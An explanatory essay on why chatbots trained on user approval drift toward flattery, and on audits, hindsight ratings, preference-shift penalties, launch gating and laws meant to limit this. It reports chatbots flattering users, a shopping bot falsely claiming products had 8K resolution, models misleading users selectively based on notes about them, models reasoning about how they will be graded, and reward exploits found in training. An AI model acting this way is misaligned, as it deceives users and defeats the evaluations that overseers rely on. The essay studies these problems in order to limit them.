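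Some problems are also easier to fix when a single model writes everything. After Facebook changed its ranking points, it had to wait for thousands of publishers and politicians to respond, whereas OpenAI replaced its flattering version of GPT-4o for everyone in about a day. However, new ranking points take effect the next time the software ranks posts, while a chatbot keeps what it has learned until someone retrains or replaces it. Even then, old behaviors can return, as emojis did when Meta trained its AI characters on logged conversations.

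Chatbots are probably rewarded for different behaviour as well. On Facebook, one provocative post could start an argument among hundreds of people and collect 30 points for each long comment. A chatbot can usually provoke only the person it is talking to, who can close the window. Provocation may still work, since BlenderBot's replies became more controversial when researchers selected among its drafts to keep people writing, much as a feed selects posts. But agreeing seems a safer way than arguing to win a single reader's approval.

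Asking users what they want may do little to stop chatbots from agreeing with them too readily. In the Twitter audit, feeds based on people's stated preferences were calmer, but they left out tweets from the other side and kept attacks on opponents. People who discussed their own conflicts with an agreeable chatbot likewise rated it more highly than a critical one. Surveys are therefore more likely to reveal that a chatbot annoys its users than that it flatters them.

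The problems with the signals carry over most directly to chatbots. Facebook counted an angry reaction as interest when it often meant objection, and Meta AI's reward model counted a heart as praise for a reply when it often marked the end of a conversation. Both signals were rare relative to the number of posts or replies, but they had large effects on the content that received them. A chatbot company can also set the same condition Zuckerberg did, by refusing any correction that lowers its approval ratings.

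Outsiders have a harder time studying these effects in chatbots. Peretti could see how his competitors' posts were doing, and Milli and colleagues could compare Twitter's ranking with a chronological list of recent tweets. Chatbot conversations are private, and the nearest equivalent to the chronological list is the same model before it was trained on user reactions, which the company may never release.

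The two kinds of loop combine when people use language models to write their posts. A party's social media team learns what draws comments by trying different posts and checking the response. The model that wrote Twitter posts in a study by Pan and colleagues did the same within a single session, and its tone changed in similar ways.

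## Ways to detect and limit the drift

A company can try to limit drift by checking outcomes that its logs miss, collecting better user signals, changing how it uses those signals in training, or refusing to launch a model even if it scores well. Most of the evidence on these measures comes from social networks and simulations, because chatbot makers have published few tests of them.

### Checking the log against what happened

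The most direct check is an audit in which the shop picks 400 contained contacts at random, telephones those customers two weeks later, and asks whether the parcel or a refund has arrived. In the earlier example of a thousand weekly contacts, the bot solved 79% of contained problems before the shop hid the hand-off to staff and 66% afterwards. One audit before the change and one after would be enough to detect that 13-point drop, since chance typically produces a difference of only about three points.

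Gradual drift is harder to catch. The shop would need roughly 16,000 customers per version to distinguish even the fastest round of the thirty-round example from chance. But between rounds 10 and 20, real help fell by more than ten points, which audits of 400 customers would probably detect. It therefore makes sense to compare each version with a much older one as well as with its predecessor. Audits still miss people who don't answer the telephone, and customers who have given up on the shop may be the least likely to answer.

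Developers can get faster results by replaying a fixed set of prompts on every version. User adaptation can't distort the comparison, because every version receives the same requests. Meta tested its predictions of heart reactions this way, using 10,000 prompts. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* suggests using these predictions to block versions that would please users less, but only together with checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety. The other checks are needed because the predictions mainly capture a positive tone.

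A fixed set of requests eventually goes out of date. The replay of image prompts showed that testing a new model with requests written for an old one can make the new model look worse than it is. Conversations are also harder to replay than single messages, because a user's second message responds to the old model's answer and may make no sense after the new model's. Help Net Security's *Sycophantic chatbots and the harms that build over many chats* points out that checking one output at a time misses harm that accumulates over weeks.

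A model may also detect that it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports that model's safety tests, has a section on models that reason about how they will be graded. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a note stating that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### Small groups and slow effects

Averages can hide serious harm to a few people. If a chatbot begins to encourage addiction in half of its conversations with a vulnerable 2% of users, the overall rate rises by only one percentage point. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Staff from several platforms had often seen ranking changes affect people differently depending on age, country or how much they used the product, though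 others thought large differences were rare. One response is to judge a change by its effect on the worst-affected users. Researchers have described a version of YouTube's recommender designed to reduce unhealthy content for the 5% of people who see the most of it.

A chatbot company would have to sample vulnerable users deliberately, because a random audit of 400 people would include only about eight from a group that makes up 2% of users. Identifying vulnerable users would require sensitive information, which should stay out of the model's input because the models that Williams and colleagues trained misled users selectively, based on notes about them.

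Other effects appear too late for a launch test, which typically runs for one or two weeks, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Platforms can detect some of these effects by keeping a randomly chosen group of users on a different version for months or years. Facebook, for example, removed some of its quality rules, including those against clickbait, from the feeds of one such group. After a month, these users were more active than everyone else, with about 0.4% more posts viewed. After two years, they were less active. YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos had reduced watch time by 0.5% after three weeks but eventually raised it. In both cases, a team relying on a short test would have concluded that the lower-quality feed was better for business.

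These comparisons still measure activity, so a chatbot that made people dependent on it might look better the longer the test ran. The old version also has to be a good baseline, and GG would have been a poor one for HH because both had reportedly learned from user reactions. People who stay on an old chatbot for two years also miss later safety improvements, which makes a long test hard to justify for the users most at risk.

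### Ratings after the outcome

A rating at the end of a conversation depends partly on what the user expects to happen next, and the chatbot can influence those expectations. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose asking for the rating after the user has seen the outcome. Letting people act on bad advice would be slow and sometimes unethical, so the researchers have a language model simulate the outcome.

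They tested this mainly with a chatbot that advised shoppers choosing among three products. Shoppers had to ask the chatbot about the products' features, all of which it could see. A shopper scored 0 if she bought nothing and −1 if her purchase lacked the feature she needed. If she bought a suitable product, her score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price she paid.

When the researchers trained the chatbot on simulated shoppers' immediate ratings, the ratings rose while the scores fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two of the three products had 8K resolution when none did. When the shoppers instead gave their ratings after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, both ratings and scores rose.

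Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people, randomly assigned each to one of two trained chatbots, and measured regret by whether buyers chose to return the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score for the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
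| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company comparing the chatbots by immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference, even though one chatbot led most of its buyers to regret their purchase.

The simulator does not have to be perfect for this to work. It predicts the results of a purchase without access to what the chatbot said about the product, so the chatbot can't get a better rating by making the simulator too optimistic. A bad simulator would still train the chatbot to give bad advice. Shopping is also an unusually easy case, because a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't. Rating advice about a quarrel in hindsight would be harder, because the simulator would have to predict whether a friend would accept an apology.

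The human study also gave no further information to people who had bought nothing, so someone the chatbot had wrongly talked out of a good purchase would have had no reason to lower her rating. The booking experiment had the same gap, where filtering led the model to talk users out of their trips.

The training reduced sycophancy less than hallucinations. On general tests unrelated to shopping, the average score for avoiding hallucinations rose from 0.44 to 0.50, while a measure of sycophancy fell only from 0.685 to 0.667.

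### Asking people directly

Surveys can reach a random sample of users, whereas thumbs-up ratings come only from people who choose to click. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already asked users about individual posts, such as whether a post was worth their time. Several platforms have trained models to predict how users who weren't surveyed would answer. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used such predictions to help rank political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

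Predictions of people's survey answers are often weak. One platform said the correlation between predicted and actual answers was typically about 0.2, which means the predictions explain about 4% of the variation. Answers also depend on the wording. People respond differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make others angry. A company can therefore look for a question that supports a decision it already wants to make. Former employees say Facebook chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

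Surveys about people's lives in general rarely detect the effects of ranking changes. According to Cunningham and colleagues, these changes usually shift measures of well-being or polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. An experiment needs more than 6,000 people in each group to detect an effect of that size reliably. When Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its "meaningful social interactions" ranking, it found no difference in general well-being between them and a group that had gone without the ranking for six months. The result does not support Zuckerberg's earlier claim that the change would improve well-being, but it also can't rule out harm to a small number of users.

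Platforms have had some success judging content by whether it appeals to different groups of users, which does not require a survey. Facebook found that comments that appealed to people with different political views tended to be of higher quality than those that appealed to only one side. A chatbot's answer usually has a single reader, so its maker would have to show the answer to other people to get a similar signal. For advice about a quarrel, these could be people with no stake in it, like the Reddit readers in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

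### Limiting the influence of approval

Better signals don't remove the need to decide how much approval should count. Suppose the shop trains its bot on the score

estimated help + w × approval,

where w is the weight on approval. Honest answers have 60% for both measures, and reassuring ones have 35% for help and 72% for approval. Reassurance then wins only if w is greater than 25/12, or about 2.1. But if the shop overestimates the help that reassurance provides and puts it at 55%, any weight above 5/12, or 0.42, is enough. The safe weight therefore depends on how accurately the shop measures help.

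The shop could instead reject any answer whose estimated help is below 50% and choose the remaining answer with the highest approval. Meta's researchers suggested a condition of this kind but did not test it. If the shop overestimated the reassuring answer's help at 55%, that answer would pass the check and be chosen, whereas a weighted score with w at 0.3 would still favour the honest answer. The therapy experiments also show the risk of relying on filters, since the model learned harmful behaviour from borderline answers that had passed them. Cursor's fixes to Composer's reward worked on specific exploits, but only after engineers had noticed them.

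### Taking away the reward for changing people

A product may earn approval by changing what its users like, and a weight on approval does not address this. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, argue that companies should estimate such changes before deploying a recommender. They use past choices to train a model of how preferences develop, then simulate how the same people's preferences would change under a new recommender.

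One method discourages unwanted changes in a user's preferences by scoring each recommendation against three sets of preferences: her current ones, her initial ones, and those she would have developed if the recommendations had been random. The random case is a rough stand-in for having no recommender. Training then maximises the sum of the three scores.

| Score in simulation | Trained for long-term engagement | Trained on all three scores |
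|---|---|---|
| By current preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By preferences under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The ordinary recommender made users engage with things they would once have disliked. The penalised one largely avoided this, but engagement fell by 30%, a drop that few companies would accept without outside pressure. The higher sum is unsurprising, because the researchers trained for it. They also built simulated users whose preferences were worth manipulating. The method assumes that the company knows how preferences lead to choices, and even if it worked on real people, it would also discourage welcome changes, such as learning to enjoy jazz.

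*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes ignoring any reward that a system gains by changing the user, rather than penalising the changes themselves. In the paper's simplest example, a robot has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path, and ordinary training would teach the robot to push him into the river. The proposed method calculates the value of each action as if the person were still on the path, so pushing him earns nothing and the robot goes the long way round. If he falls in by accident, the robot will use the short path, because it no longer has to push anyone.

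The equivalent for a recommender is to calculate clicks as if users' preferences had developed under some default policy. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the simulated news recommender that Krueger and colleagues had built. Preferences drifted more slowly, and predictions stayed about as accurate. Krueger and colleagues' remedy, moving programs between copies of the environment, slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it.

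Drift continued, however, because the simulated readers became more interested in whatever they saw, and even random recommendations changed them somewhat. Removing the incentive to change people helps only if the system is unlikely to harm them as a side effect. The method also requires a simulation of what users would have been like under the default, and experiments alone can't provide one over several steps without further assumptions.

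Both methods would do little to reduce flattery that people already enjoy. A user can rate a chatbot highly for telling her she was right in a quarrel, even if the chatbot hasn't changed her preferences.

### Which version of the user should count

Designers of any method that penalises changes in people's preferences have to decide which preferences to protect. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget this and order her a burger. The assistant has to override either her earlier request or her present one. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction could instead soothe her worries about her health until she is content to eat badly.

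In another example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, and he values the first one he sees at −100 points. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he values each later one at +100. If leaving him alone earns 0 points, a system that adds up his reactions over three steps does better by converting him, which earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Bob is happy with the result, though he would have been horrified by it at the start.

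Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose judgement counts.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | It can pay to make the user easier to please |
| The user's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| The user's at the start | Old preferences become locked in |
| The user's as they would have developed without the AI | The AI can't help the user develop better ones, and may still influence them badly |
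| The user's at each moment, with no influence on preferences allowed | Doing nothing may be the only option |
| The user's now, without considering the future | Clickbait still pays |
| That of one version of the user, chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| That of every possible version, all of whom must be at least as well off as without the AI | Doing nothing may be the only option |

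Changing how far ahead the system plans does not solve the problem in every case. Planning only one step ahead would protect Bob, because the reward for converting him comes later. But clickbait is rewarded immediately, and the system accounts for the resulting loss of trust only if it plans further ahead.

Hindsight ratings are limited because they rely on the user's later judgement. That judgement is better informed when, for example, a shopper has learned that her television lacks 8K resolution. But a Claude user who has come to believe something false would still give a favourable rating afterwards, because the conversation has changed the standard by which he judges it.

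The last rule in the table would at least forbid the clearest cases. Allan Brooks would presumably have rejected his three weeks with ChatGPT both before they began and after he realised what had happened, so his enthusiasm during them would not have justified them. But the rule would also forbid many changes that someone might later be grateful for. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a definitive answer exists, but they remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without one.

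### Giving someone the power to stop a launch

Measurements can only limit drift if someone is able to act on bad results. In May 2025, days after withdrawing its flattering update, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even if A/B tests looked good and the only evidence of a problem came from an imperfect measure or testers' impressions. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before launch. Volunteers may be good at spotting strange behaviour, but people who sign up to criticise a chatbot are probably not the users most likely to be taken in by it.

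The GPT-5 system card, quoted in the LessWrong commentary *GPT-5s Are Alive*, shows that OpenAI did start measuring sycophancy. On a fixed set of messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. It is encouraging that both measures improved, because a model that had only learned to pass the fixed test would not have improved so much in real conversations. The commentary welcomes the improvement but raises the concern that developers will end up with flattery that people don't notice, which would be more dangerous.

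In October 2025 OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compared the August and October versions of ChatGPT's default model and introduced a set of tests for emotional reliance. The company says its work with more than 170 mental health experts led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards. Language models graded the safety tests, so the results depend partly on how well those models detect subtle problems.

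These figures suggest that newer models flatter less than GPT-4o did. They don't show whether OpenAI would keep its promise to hold back a model that flattered more and won its A/B test. That month, the head of ChatGPT reportedly worried that the safer model was not connecting with users.

### What the law reaches

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. A company might have to retrain a chatbot that broke these rules, but the rules don't regulate the company's use of thumbs-up ratings or retention targets. Mild flattery would also seldom meet the test of significant harm.

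California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, mostly regulates what users see. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if they might otherwise be misled, remind users known to be minors to take a break at least every three hours, and have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts. OpenAI had already introduced break reminders for long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025. An early draft of the law would have come closer to regulating companies' targets by restricting unpredictable rewards and other ways of encouraging engagement, but legislators removed that part.

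China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, according to the South China Morning Post. Help Net Security reports that the rules set emotional boundaries and call on providers to prevent overdependence and the replacement of social interaction. Providers therefore have a reason to question their retention figures, since dependent users raise them. The draft that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 covered more of the feedback loop. It barred providers from making dependence a design goal and required separate consent before they trained models on users' conversations.

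Most of the rules in Help Net Security's survey rely on telling users that they are dealing with a machine. Some people still think of a chatbot as human after being told, and Allan Brooks knew he was talking to an AI.
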